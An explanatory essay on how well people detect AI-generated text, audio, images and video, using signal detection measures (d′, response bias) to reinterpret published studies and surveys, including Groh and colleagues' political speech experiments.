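# Why deception capabilities differ across text, audio, image and video

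## How people judge whether media is real, and how that is measured

Synthetic media are text, sound, images or video that an AI system has made, wholly or in part. Much of it is harmless, such as an AI-drafted office email or a synthetic voice reading out train times. Deepfakes are synthetic media that show or voice a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. The AI model that made an item is its generator, and the form in which the item reaches people (text, audio, image or video) is its medium.

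An employee might have to decide whether to trust an email from a manager, a voicemail, a photograph of a signed contract or a video call, each supporting the same urgent payment. Researchers have run many experiments on how well people tell genuine items from synthetic ones, but the experiments often tested different judgments or scored them differently. Comparing their scores therefore often doesn't show in which medium people do worst.

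### Naturalness, identity and the decision to act

A naturalness judgment is about whether something was made by AI or is a genuine recording or a human's own work. An identity judgment is about who is speaking, writing or shown. The decision to act is separate from both, since people can get either judgment wrong and come to no harm, or get one right and still lose money. The employee may correctly notice that the manager's email reads like chatbot prose, but the manager may still have sent it. The employee may also be completely fooled by a voice on the phone but avoid harm through a call-back check, ringing the manager on a known number before paying. Someone else may find the voice slightly odd and pay anyway because the caller seems to outrank them.

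The naturalness judgment matters more for some media than for others. AI authorship alone does not make a text fraudulent. Honest people use AI to draft letters, and scammers can write their own messages; the fraud lies in a false statement about the sender or the facts. With a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, the sound itself misrepresents who is speaking. Research sometimes groups these cases together. *As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers under a definition of "deepfake" that included AI-written text as well as voices, faces and video. Failing to spot AI prose and failing to spot a cloned voice both lower a person's score on such a measure, but only the second necessarily means the person mistook who was speaking.

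Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, separated naturalness from identity by showing 24 people silent clips of celebrities, face-swapped clips, and unaltered clips of human look-alikes. A look-alike clip shows the wrong person in a genuine video. The material came from Celeb-DF, a public collection of face swaps from 2019, and from celebrity videos that the team gathered. Viewers judged the look-alikes correctly 95% of the time but accepted 32% of the manipulated clips of well-known people. The percentages deserve little weight because the study used few viewers and old fakes, but the contrast is still informative. People are good at noticing a wrong face, but a face swap supplies the right one, so recognizing the person makes the fake more convincing. Once the features match, viewers can catch the fake only by judging whether it looks natural.

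### Hit rates, false alarms and sensitivity

Most detection experiments present items one at a time and ask "real or fake?" Psychologists analyse tasks of this kind with signal detection theory, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas. The hit rate is the share of fakes that people correctly call fake. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine items that people wrongly call fake. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. (Labels vary between papers, which is a nuisance. Arisoy and colleagues use "false positive" for a fake that a viewer accepted, where many others use it for a genuine item that a viewer rejected.)

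Although accuracy is the simplest of these measures to understand, it is the easiest to misread because it combines how well people can tell fake from real with how readily they answer "fake". Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each item gives a person some impression of fakeness, and that the person answers "fake" when the impression exceeds a threshold. Fakes give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions from fake and genuine items overlap. A person who lowers the threshold therefore catches more fakes but also mislabels more genuine items. Doing better on both counts requires less overlap.

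Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression from fakes and the average impression from genuine items, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero is guessing. The viewer's leaning has its own measure:

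c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means a leaning towards "real", a negative c a leaning towards "fake", and zero no leaning at all.

Suppose a viewer catches 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 30% of genuine items. Since z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.30) is −0.524, the viewer's sensitivity (d′) is about 0.78 and response bias (c) is about 0.14. Two other hypothetical viewers, one more trusting and one more suspicious, have the same sensitivity.

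| Invented viewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Accuracy if half the items are fake | Accuracy if 1 in 100 is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 | 65% | 70% |
| Trusting | 40% | 15% | 0.78 | 0.64 | 63% | 85% |
| Suspicious | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.64 | 63% | 40% |

The viewers in this table are equally good at telling fake from real, but when fakes are rare, their accuracy ranges from 40% to 85%. Another viewer who called everything real without looking would score 99%.

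Rarity does something worse to the items that people flag. Suppose 10,000 items arrive and 100 of them are fake. The moderate viewer flags 60 of the fakes, along with 30% of the 9,900 genuine items, which is 2,970. Of 3,030 flagged items, then, about 2% are fake. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, give the general rule, a form of Bayes' theorem:

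share of flagged items that are fake = (hit rate × share fake) ÷ (hit rate × share fake + false-alarm rate × share genuine)

The same viewer's flags would be right two times in three if half the items were fake. If only one item in 100 were fake, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 30% to about 0.6% for even half the flags to be right.

The formulas can also change how we interpret a published result. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) had 1,768 people judge voice clips in an online game, with fakes from 138 speech generators, and compared the results with a 2021 round that used 13 older generators. The hit rate barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while the false alarm rate rose from 27.3% to 35.9%. They conclude that listeners have grown more distrustful of real speech but have not become worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech. The change in c supports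 the first claim, since it moved from about zero to −0.10, a small shift towards answering "fake". The second claim is harder to accept, because d′ fell from about 1.21 to 0.92. If listeners had only become more suspicious, their hit rate should have risen to about 80%. It didn't, so fake and genuine clips must have become harder to tell apart. It is unclear whether this is because the fakes improved or because the genuine recordings were different, since both sets of clips changed between the two rounds.

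Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is independent of a viewer's tendency to answer "real" or "fake" only if the impressions made by real and fake items both follow normal curves with equal spread, which a plain real-or-fake task cannot test. Scores also depend on the task. If an experimenter shows a fake beside a genuine item and asks which is which, the viewer needs no threshold for calling an item fake, and the moderate viewer above would score about 71% instead of 65% with no gain in skill. Some tasks also allow a third answer. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) had people judge whether their online teammates were AI or human, and excluded "not sure" answers when calculating d′.

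### Truth bias and truth-default theory

Truth bias is the tendency to answer "real" when unsure. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, found a clear case of it among paid online workers who judged videos with sound in October 2025. The workers wrongly flagged 22.5% of authentic clips. They missed 54.7% of the manipulated clips from AV-Deepfake1M, a 2024 collection, and 36.7% of those from the Trusted Media Challenge, a 2022 collection. Those rates put c at about 0.44 and 0.21, although three-quarters of the clips were manipulated and a leaning towards "fake" would have paid off. (That mix also drags down accuracy. On AV-Deepfake1M it comes to about 53%, and the same workers with the same habits would have scored about 77% had one clip in 100 been fake.)

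The leaning is not universal. Müller and Choong's listeners leaned slightly the other way. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), where exactly half the clips were fake, hearing participants answered "fake" 49.1% of the time, while deaf and hard-of-hearing participants did so 56.1% of the time.

The best-known explanation of truth bias is truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed from decades of experiments on people lying to one another. Levine argues in *Duped* that people ordinarily accept what others tell them without considering whether it is true, and that this serves them well because most lies come from a few prolific liars. They begin to doubt only when something prompts them, such as a motive to lie, an inconsistency, a warning, or a researcher's questionnaire. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine,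 2021) gives the example of psychology experiments, where researchers often have assistants pose as fellow participants and the real participants almost never suspect them. Levine's *When to believe lies* reports an average accuracy of 54% in experiments that ask people outright to sort truths from lies, and even then people believe more often than they doubt.

Believing by default is sensible when lies are rare. The moderate viewer in the example above would challenge 2,970 genuine messages to catch 60 fakes, and few offices could work like that. But these figures count errors without including their cost. One accepted fake may lose a company more money than thousands of needless phone calls would. The fraudster also chooses which message to fake, and needs a request ordinary enough to raise no doubt. The victim of such a request never considers whether it is fake, which is different from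 failing a detection test.

Suspicion alone does little to improve people's overall accuracy. In Levine's experiments, forewarned people caught more lies but also disbelieved more truths, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In signal detection terms, the warning shifted their threshold for judging something a lie but didn't change their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell lies from truths.

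The psychologist Street disputes that belief is a default. He proposed in 2015 that people make informed, adaptive judgments in a world that offers them few good clues. *Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares this account with Levine's. In Street's account, people reach "true" and "false" by the same process, weighing whatever information they have by how telling it seems, whereas Levine argues that a judgment of "false" needs a trigger first. They agree that their theories make many of the same predictions about behaviour, but the predictions might differ for publicity about deepfakes. If Street is right, knowing that fakes are common should slightly affect every judgment. Levine's theory implies that this knowledge should have no effect until something brings it to mind. Both theories are about human liars, so applying them to synthetic media is an extrapolation, although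 the idea that people seldom consider whether they are being deceived seems to apply there too.

### The laboratory and ordinary life

Unlike people on an ordinary working day, participants in a typical detection experiment are told that some items are fake, see a set in which about half the items are fake, and face no consequence for a wrong answer.

Lewis and colleagues tested the effect of the warning on 1,093 people in the United Kingdom, using a deepfake of the actor Tom Cruise by the visual-effects artist Chris Ume. Without a warning, people who saw the deepfake among four genuine clips were about as likely to report something out of the ordinary (32.9%) as people who saw only genuine clips (34.1%). Another group was told in advance that at least one of the five clips was fake, and 21.6% of them picked out only the fake. Choosing one clip at random would succeed 20% of the time, but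 that comparison understates how well the group did, because nearly half of its members chose several clips. The study used only one deepfake, which was unusually good for its time. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) suggests a similar pattern for deepfake videos of that period, with 51% accuracy among people who were not looking for fakes and 66% among people who were, but the two figures come from different studies.

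*Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility to Deepfakes* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2024) shows the effect of rarity most clearly. The fakes were face swaps from a 2019 collection, and all participants knew what they were looking for. People caught 73.3% of the fakes when half the videos were fake, but only 54.8% when one in five was. Their sensitivity did not change significantly, but they were less willing to answer "fake" when fakes were rarer. Distraction, blurred video and two-second clips also lowered the share of fakes caught, to between 65% and 67%, and these conditions did reduce sensitivity.

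People also miss more face mismatches when mismatches are rare. In an experiment described in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, people comparing faces to catch impostors missed a quarter of the mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of them when only one pair in ten was. *You shall not pass* estimates that under 1% of travellers at real checkpoints have a fake ID, and suggests that laboratory tests probably understate the resulting errors.

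The effect of having no stakes is harder to assess. Josephs and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which paying people for right answers did not improve their detection of deepfake videos, so trying harder may not help much by itself. But real stakes also give people a reason to look for evidence beyond the item itself, so laboratory experiments may underestimate their ability to detect fakes. Levine reports that outside the laboratory, people rarely catch a lie by watching the liar and instead find out afterwards, from a confession or from evidence that contradicts the story. An employee who doubts a voicemail supposedly from their manager can phone the manager, ask a colleague or wait a day, while a participant in an experiment has only the clip to judge.

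## Surveys that compare text, audio, images and video

Most detection experiments test one medium. To rank the media, researchers have to either average many such experiments or run a survey that tests several media at once. They have tried both, and the rankings differ.

### Averaging earlier experiments

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of *As good as chance*, used the first approach. It is a meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of earlier results and estimates the uncertainty of that average. It covers 56 papers with 86,155 participants. In the table, an "effect" is one result, and a single paper can supply several. The last column converts a second measure, the odds ratio, into a percentage.

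| Medium | Effects | Share of fakes caught | 95% interval | Share implied by the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.08% | 38.23–83.18% | 45% |
| Video | 26 | 57.31% | 47.80–66.57% | 40% |
| Images | 18 | 53.16% | 42.12–64.64% | 35% |
| Text | 15 | 52.00% | 37.42–65.88% | 40% |
| All media | 67 | 55.54% | 48.87–62.10% | 39% |

The literature searches ended in October 2024, so these figures describe a mixture of older generators, all from before 2025. They also don't establish a ranking of the four media. Every interval includes 50%, and the average for each medium lies inside the intervals of the other three. All four results would be unsurprising if people caught 55% of fakes in every medium. The average detection rate is ten points higher for audio than for text, but a rough calculation from the two intervals gives that difference a margin of about 27 points either way,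 so audio fakes may have been much easier to catch than AI-written text, or somewhat harder.

Diel and colleagues call these figures both "accuracy" and "detection rates (sensitivity)". In medicine, sensitivity means the hit rate, which here would be the share of fakes that people correctly identified. If these figures are hit rates, 50% is not a natural benchmark, because someone who answers "fake" every time would score 100%. A hit rate of 55.54% would give a d′ of about 0.66 if people wrongly flagged 30% of genuine items, but a d′ of zero if they wrongly flagged 55.54%. Diel and colleagues also pooled the d′ values that some papers reported and found no significant difference from guessing, which is better evidence that people did badly.

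The odds ratio is harder to interpret. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 50% chance has odds of 1 and a 60% chance has odds of 1.5. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. The pooled ratio was 0.64, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.79. Diel and colleagues convert it to a 39% chance of detecting a fake, which is worse than guessing. This conversion, 0.64 ÷ (1 + 0.64) = 0.39, works only if the comparison is with odds of 1.

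If the odds ratio instead compares people's success on fakes with their success on genuine items, a value below 1 shows only that they were right less often about the fakes, which truth bias alone would cause. For example, if people were right about 60% of genuine items, an odds ratio of 0.64 would mean they correctly identified about 49% of fakes. Their d′ would be about 0.23, slightly better than guessing.

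Whichever reading is correct, people can't have caught both 55.54% and 39% of the same fakes. The two figures pool different numbers of results (67 and 62), and they differ by more than audio and text do. The order of the media also changes, with images last on the second measure and text level with video. Only the experiments that gave people help, such as feedback, AI assistance or an exaggerated version of the fake's flaws, produced a hit rate clearly above 50% (65.14%, with an interval from 55.21% to 74.46%). Some of that gain may come from suspicion, as it did among Levine's forewarned participants.

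Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026 but did not average them because they differed so much. Ramos counted the results whose 95% interval was entirely above 50%. These included all three voice results, three of the seven image results and two of the 24 text results. Ramos concludes that people do best with voices, then images, then text.

This count is a poor way to compare the media because it depends heavily on how many people each study recruited. Ramos calculated the intervals from the number of raters, and ten of the text studies had 20 raters or fewer. In one of them, two raters identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result failed the test because no result from two people can pass under this method. Text might have ranked last only because researchers often recruit a handful of surgeons or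 lecturers to judge it.

### Testing several media in one survey

A single survey can at least show each medium to comparable groups of people. For *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023), Frank, Herbert and colleagues recruited 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China between June and September 2022 and randomly assigned each person to audio, images or text. They kept 2,609 after removing people who finished unusually quickly or slowly or gave every item the same rating. Each participant rated about 30 items on a scale from "definitely non-human" to "definitely human". Half the items were fake, but participants didn't know the proportion.

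The team made the fake speech with Tacotron 2 and HiFi-GAN, which together turn a script into sound, and the fake faces with StyleGAN2, an image generator by NVIDIA. For text, they gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 the headline and summary of a news story and had it write the rest. The real articles came from a major news organization in each country.

| Accuracy in 2022 | Audio | Images | Text |
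|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.57% | 48.58% | 51.50% |
| Germany | 59.15% | 45.90% | 54.48% |
| China | 51.73% | 49.93% | 52.45% |

These figures are overall accuracy on equal numbers of fake and genuine items. Guessing would score 50%, and most of the figures are close to that. Germans did worse than guessing on images because they rated 79% of the fake faces as human but only 71% of the real ones.

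Before collecting data, Frank and colleagues registered a prediction that images would be the most convincing fakes, followed by audio and then text. Images were the most convincing, but the team concluded that audio, not text, was the least. They offer two explanations. First, the speech system had to deliver an exact script in a believable voice, with the right pitch and rhythm, while GPT-3 could continue a news summary in many equally acceptable ways. Second, GPT-3 was far larger than the speech model and had learned from far more data. Both explanations concern the generators and their tasks, so neither gives a reason to think that people are better at detecting fakes by ear than by eye.

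The German audio also seems to have been poor. Germans rated 59% of the fake clips as human, compared with 72% in the United States, even though they trusted genuine recordings slightly more. Frank and colleagues thought the German clips sounded more "robotic" and noisier than the English and Chinese ones, but they could not confirm that this caused the result.

Outside Germany, the evidence that audio is the least convincing medium is weak. American and Chinese participants were both slightly more accurate on text than on audio. The team based its conclusion on a statistical model of the fake items alone. When the researchers left out the German clips, audio was still the least convincing medium in that model, but by a smaller margin. Chinese participants probably account for much of that margin. They rated only 55% of the fake clips as human, but they also rated only 58% of the genuine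 clips as human, so the low figure for fakes reflects doubt about recordings in general more than skill at detection.

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, left out text but included video, both silent and with sound. They tested 1,276 people in North America with fakes from various publicly available generators from before 2024. To imitate a social media feed, they asked people to scroll through the items at their usual browsing pace. Accuracy was 49.4% for images, 50.7% for silent video, 53.7% for audio and 54.5% for video with sound.

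The five points between the best and worst media are small beside the difference between genuine and fake items. People were right about 64.6% of the genuine items but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content. The hit rate was therefore 38.8% and the false-alarm rate 35.4%, which gives:

d′ = z(0.388) − z(0.354) ≈ −0.28 + 0.37 = 0.09

That means people have almost no ability to tell fake from real. The response bias, c, is about 0.33, a clear leaning towards answering "real". People therefore score better on genuine items much more because of this truth bias than because of any skill at recognizing them.

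The differences between media were so small that the choice of items could easily have determined their ranking. Half of the images in the survey were faces, which people judged correctly 46.6% of the time, compared with 49.9% for food, 51.7% for animals and 54.7% for landscapes. Faces remained harder to judge when the researchers controlled for the type of model behind each image. They suggest that people overlook small flaws in faces because they take in a face as a whole but examine other objects part by part. Without the faces, average accuracy for images would have been about 52%, higher than for silent video. Landscapes alone would have tied with video with sound for the highest accuracy.

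Participants were also slightly more accurate on clips in a language they spoke fluently than on clips in a foreign language: 55.3% against 52.3% for audio, 56.5% against 52.0% for video with sound, and 52.0% against 49.5% for silent video. Cooke and colleagues think that familiarity with a language makes people more sensitive to flaws in it. But only 75 participants reported fluency in any language besides English, so the comparison is mostly between English clips and all the others. The result would look the same if the generators handled English differently or if the English clips happened to be easier. The difference also appeared in silent video, which is a little odd if familiarity with the language explains it.

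Cooke and colleagues found that older participants did worse in every medium and that their accuracy fell most steeply where there was sound, which they suspect is due to hearing loss. Video with sound was the medium where younger people did best and older people did worst, so a ranking of the media for one age group would be wrong for the other. Frank and colleagues found a strong effect of age only for the German audio, where the predicted chance of a right answer fell from about 69% among the youngest participants to 51% among the oldest. Where nearly everyone is guessing, accuracy has little room to fall with age.

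The most informative comparison in Cooke and colleagues' survey used 30 video clips, shown to one group with sound and to another without. Accuracy was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without. Because both groups saw the same images, neither the subject of the clips nor the quality of the faked images can explain the difference. The researchers cite a similar benefit from sound in Groh and colleagues' work on political speeches.

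Silent clips and clips with sound came with different questions. For silent clips, people chose between "authentic" and "synthetic". For clips with sound, they had four options, because the picture, the sound, both or neither could be fake. If only the exact answer counted as correct, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. But if any answer that mentioned synthetic content counted as correct for a fake clip, random guessing would score about 55% on the survey's mix of 15 genuine and 23 fake clips. The reported 54.5% for video with sound is far above chance under the first rule and no better than chance under the second.

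The same difficulty affects the survey's most practical finding, about clips that pair a fake picture with real sound. People judged 43.4% of these clips correctly, compared with about 49% of clips in which both were fake. Cooke and colleagues attribute this to clips with real sound having fewer flaws to notice. That is plausible, and it would help a forger who puts a new face on a genuine recording. But someone who noticed the fake picture might also have wrongly suspected the sound, which would count as a wrong answer under the stricter scoring rule. The two groups also contained different clips, and only a few of them (15 and 8), so a few unusually good face swaps could have produced the gap.

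### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In the journal version of *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke and colleagues predicted that differences of this kind would eventually become negligible as generators improved. But in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested newer fakes and found a larger difference in the opposite direction. The same 172 people judged 40 faces and 40 voices. The fake faces came from Adobe Firefly, and the fake voices were clones made with an ElevenLabs tool. People were right about 65.5% of the faces (d′ of 0.85) and 54.0% of the voices (d′ of 0.20).

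In all the earlier rankings, audio had been easier than images. The reversal can't be due to a difference between the people who judged faces and those who judged voices, since they were the same people. Hearing loss is unlikely too, because all of them were between 18 and 30 and none reported hearing difficulties. Each face stayed on screen for 2.75 seconds, the average length of a voice clip, and participants could play each clip only once. The obvious remaining suspects are the two generators and the particular items. (Using recognition software, Ivory and colleagues found that the fake faces were more distinct from real ones than the cloned voices were from real voices, but this did not statistically account for the difference in accuracy.)

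Firefly's faces also seem to have been easier to spot than the older StyleGAN2 faces, on which Frank and colleagues' participants scored between 46% and 50%. Ivory and colleagues showed people labelled examples first, which may have helped. Still, a newer generator doesn't necessarily make more deceptive fakes, so it would be a mistake to rank media by how recent their generators are.

People's skill at detecting fake faces barely predicted their skill at detecting fake voices. Performance on one task explained about 2% of the variation in performance on the other, and the link was not statistically significant. People were about equally confident in both tasks, with average self-ratings of 3.74 out of 5 for faces and 3.79 for voices. Their confidence was some guide to whether they were right about a face, but not a useful guide for voices. Someone who has learned to spot fake portraits may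 therefore feel just as sure when judging a phone call, with much less reason to be.

In *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), students scored 49% on images and 63% on videos. The hit and false-alarm rates were 31% and 33% for images (d′ about −0.06), and 50% and 25% for videos (d′ about 0.67). The researchers had removed fake faces with visible flaws before the test, but they screened the videos mainly for things like lighting, sound quality and whether the speaker faced the camera. This gave the image fakes an advantage unrelated to the medium. The fakes were also older than the publication date suggests. The images were StyleGAN2 faces, and the videos came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a collection from about 2020.

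Combining media can help people detect AI content when the forger is careless. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, tested news and social media posts, with most of the AI text from ChatGPT and most of the pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Sensitivity was highest for social media posts with both words and pictures (d′ of 2.83) and lowest for those with words alone (0.87). The main giveaway in the combined posts was a mismatch between the words and the picture, which a forger could remove by checking one against the other.

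There is reason to be cautious about the size of these values. Shen and colleagues describe their average d′ of 1.64 as slightly better than random guessing, but a person with that d′ and no bias toward either answer would be right about 79% of the time. Either the description is wrong or their method gives values that aren't comparable with those from other surveys.

### Separating the medium from the generator

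Detection scores can differ more between generators within one medium than they do between media in these surveys. Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that American adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. A 2025 experiment by Högemann and colleagues, which Ramos reviewed, found that people caught 63.7% of AI-generated images overall, but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev.

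Detection rates for video vary at least as much. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged real clips alongside clips made with Google's Veo 3, Lightricks' LTX Video and Wan VACE. They caught 79% of the clips generated from a still image, 49% of those in which AI had extended the frame of an existing video, and 43% of those generated from a written description. This 36-point range within one medium is larger than the ten-point gap between the best and worst media in Diel and colleagues' meta-analysis. Whether a survey finds video easy or hard to judge therefore probably depends on which kinds of clip it includes.

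Large numbers of participants do not solve this problem. Frank and colleagues had thousands of participants but tested only one image generator, one language model and one type of speech system. Recruiting more people would have given a more precise estimate of how convincing those systems were, but no more evidence about how convincing audio, images or text are in general. For that question, the sample size is the number of generators, which was one per medium. Likewise, if a thousand people judge the same eight clips, their answers are evidence about only those clips.

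A fair comparison would use the same content in every medium, such as one person making the same statement in writing, in a recording and on video. A photograph can't carry a speech, so still images may need a separate comparison. The same people, or randomly assigned groups, would judge each medium with the same share of fakes, the same answer options and the same chance to look or listen again. Researchers would choose fakes the same way in every medium, either selecting the best ones or taking whatever each generator produced. They would report hit rates and false-alarm rates separately, because people who call most items fake will catch many fakes even if they can't tell fake from real.

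Researchers could hold everything constant except the generator. The only common scale for comparing the strength of a voice model and an image model may be how well each one fools people, which is what the experiment is meant to measure. Researchers could instead use several of the best publicly available generators in each medium on a given date, or give forgers the same money and time for each medium and test the results. In either case, the analysis should treat generators and items as samples, just as it treats people, so that the intervals include the uncertainty from having tested only a few of them.

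These designs would show which medium a forger could best exploit at the time of the test, but not whether people are inherently worse at judging sound than pictures. The ranking could change when a better voice model is released. Ivory and colleagues came close to matching the conditions for participants, with the same people, similar exposure times and the same two response options for both media, but they used only one generator for each. Groh and colleagues' experiments on political speeches controlled for content by keeping the words the same across media.

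## The same speeches as transcript, sound and video

In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024), Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues kept the content fixed by presenting the same political speeches as text, sound and video. They ran five experiments between 2021 and 2023 with 2,215 recruited Americans. The fakes all date from 2023 or earlier, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the comparison between formats is cleaner than in any of the surveys above.

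The study used 32 short speeches attributed to Joe Biden or Donald Trump, averaging 21 seconds. Sixteen were genuine. For the other sixteen, the researchers wrote scripts the politicians had never spoken, had professional voice actors read them, and used the lip-syncing program Wav2Lip to fit the mouths in real footage to the new words. Half the speeches matched what the public expects of the speaker and half went against it, and a separate group of 84 raters confirmed the difference.

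Each speech came in seven formats: a transcript, sound alone, sound with subtitles, silent video, silent video with subtitles, video with sound, and video with both sound and subtitles. Participants received each speech only once, in a randomly assigned format.

People wrote the fabricated scripts, so the transcripts test whether readers know what Biden or Trump would say, not whether they can recognize AI prose.

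### What each format added

In Experiment 1a, the team told 501 people that half the speeches were fabricated, asked how confident they were in each judgment, and gave them the right answer each time. Experiment 1b gave the same test to 41,313 visitors to a public website. Experiment 3, two years later, had 1,006 new participants and used a synthetic voice in place of the actors.

| Accuracy | Experiment 1a (2021, actors' voices) | Experiment 1b (2021–22, actors' voices) | Experiment 3 (2023, synthetic voice) |
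|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% | 58% |
| Silent video | 64% | 65% | not reported |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| Sound | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% | 74% |
| Video with sound and subtitles | 85% | 82% | not reported |

(Experiment 1b has one combined figure for silent video with and without subtitles. The figures for sound in Experiments 1a and 1b also combine both versions.)

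In all three experiments, people did worst with the words alone, better with a picture, better still with a voice, and best with picture and voice together. In Experiment 1a, the extra channels helped people more with recognizing fabricated speeches than with recognizing genuine ones.

*Human Detection of Political Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and Picard, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that readers could barely tell fabricated transcripts from genuine ones. They did reliably better than chance on only seven of the 32 transcripts, compared with at least 29 in every format with sound. They also leaned towards answering "real", calling just 37% of transcripts fabricated although they knew that half were. Their average confidence in these answers was 81%.

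The 43% in Experiment 1b is odd, because someone who knows nothing about American politics should score about 50%, even if they favor one answer over the other. Visitors labeled genuine transcripts as fabricated about 14 percentage points more often than they did the fabricated ones. About three-quarters of the visitors were outside the United States, and perhaps the invented speeches fitted their idea of the two men better than the real ones did. The result may not be robust, since the earliest visitors scored 53% on transcripts in the 2022 version, on a measure that weights each answer by confidence.

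### Better voices and less prompting

Sound helped a great deal in 2021, when impressionists provided the voices. In June 2023, Groh and colleagues had 302 people judge videos with sound, including two new versions of each fabricated speech (Experiment 2). One used an actor's voice and the other a text-to-speech model, which the researchers' preprint identifies as an ElevenLabs product. People detected 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice and 72% of those with a synthetic one, and they correctly accepted 86% of the genuine speeches. Sensitivity (d′) fell from about 2.03 with the actor's voice to 1.66 with the synthetic one.

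The results of Experiment 3 support the same conclusion. In 2021, people were 24 points more accurate with sound alone than with the transcript, but with synthetic voices the gap was only seven points. Accuracy on transcripts hardly changed, so the new participants were probably not worse judges in general. However, the team had also stopped telling people whether each answer was right. That feedback may teach people what a fake voice sounds like, so the better voices may not account for the whole drop.

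Experiment 3 also varied how common the fakes were. Some people saw four fakes among 20 speeches and others saw 16, and nobody knew the proportion. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the group with 16 fakes was 5.8 points worse at catching them and 7.2 points better at accepting genuine speeches. People were less willing to answer "fake" when fakes were common. Josephs and colleagues found the opposite with face swaps, where people missed more fakes when fakes were rare. Groh and colleagues suggest that their participants didn't expect so many fakes. People who assume a roughly even split and get no feedback may hesitate to call 16 of 20 speeches fake.

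For Experiment 4, the team dubbed each of the 16 genuine videos with an actor reading the same words. They asked 206 people to judge, with or without the picture, whether the voice was the president's or an actor's. Accuracy was about 80% in both cases, but people said "actor" 55% of the time when they only heard the voice and 45% when they also saw the video.

| Experiment 4 | Actor's voice correctly identified | President's voice mistaken for an actor's | d′ | c |
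|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound alone | 84.8% | 24.4% | 1.72 | −0.17 |
| Sound with genuine video | 74.9% | 15.6% | 1.68 | 0.17 |

The genuine picture barely changed people's ability to tell the voices apart, but it made them more trusting. This suggests that fake video, once its flaws disappear, may make viewers more willing to believe the voice that comes with it, while giving them no visible evidence of forgery.

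In all these experiments, people knew they were looking for fakes. In Experiment 5, run in December 2023, 200 people saw or heard speeches and simply wrote down what came to mind. Three of the researchers then read the answers for signs of suspicion.

| Share of answers expressing suspicion | Fabricated speeches | Genuine speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Sound | 13.0% | 8.6% |
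| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6% |

Video with sound prompted by far the most justified suspicion, yet two-thirds of the answers about these fakes expressed none. For sound alone, the result is worse than it looks. People voiced more suspicion of fake recordings than of fake transcripts, but they also voiced more suspicion of genuine recordings, and d′ comes to about 0.24 for sound and 0.21 for text. Unprompted listeners were thus hardly better than readers at directing their suspicion to the right speeches. (The figures for text are the least certain, because the researchers often disagreed about whether a comment on a transcript was suspicious.)

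Some participants first saw an obvious deepfake in which a man's face and glasses change shape. This raised their suspicion of fabricated speeches by 7.4 points and of genuine ones by 6.3, though only the increase for genuine speeches was statistically significant. In Levine's experiments on lying, a warning similarly made people more suspicious without making them better judges.

### Why a second channel helps

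A forger who invents a quotation only has to choose plausible words. A forged recording also needs the right voice, rhythm and background noise. A forged video needs a convincing face that matches the voice as well, with lips that close on a "b" and an expression that suits the tone. Each addition is another chance to make a mistake, and Groh and colleagues point out that a viewer who notices one glitch can be quite sure a video is fake, whereas no single detail can prove that a video is genuine. People took two to four seconds longer to answer about genuine speeches, as one would expect if they were still searching for a flaw.

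Signal detection theory gives a way to check this explanation. If sound and picture provide independent evidence, and people combine the two as well as possible, then:

d′ for both = √(d′ for sound² + d′ for picture²)

In Experiment 3, people scored 65% with sound and 62% with silent, subtitled video. For someone with no bias toward either answer, those scores correspond to a d′ of about 0.77 and 0.61. The formula gives a d′ of 0.98 for the two together, or 69% accuracy, but people scored 74%. The same calculation for Experiment 1a, using silent video without subtitles, predicts 83%, and people scored 86%.

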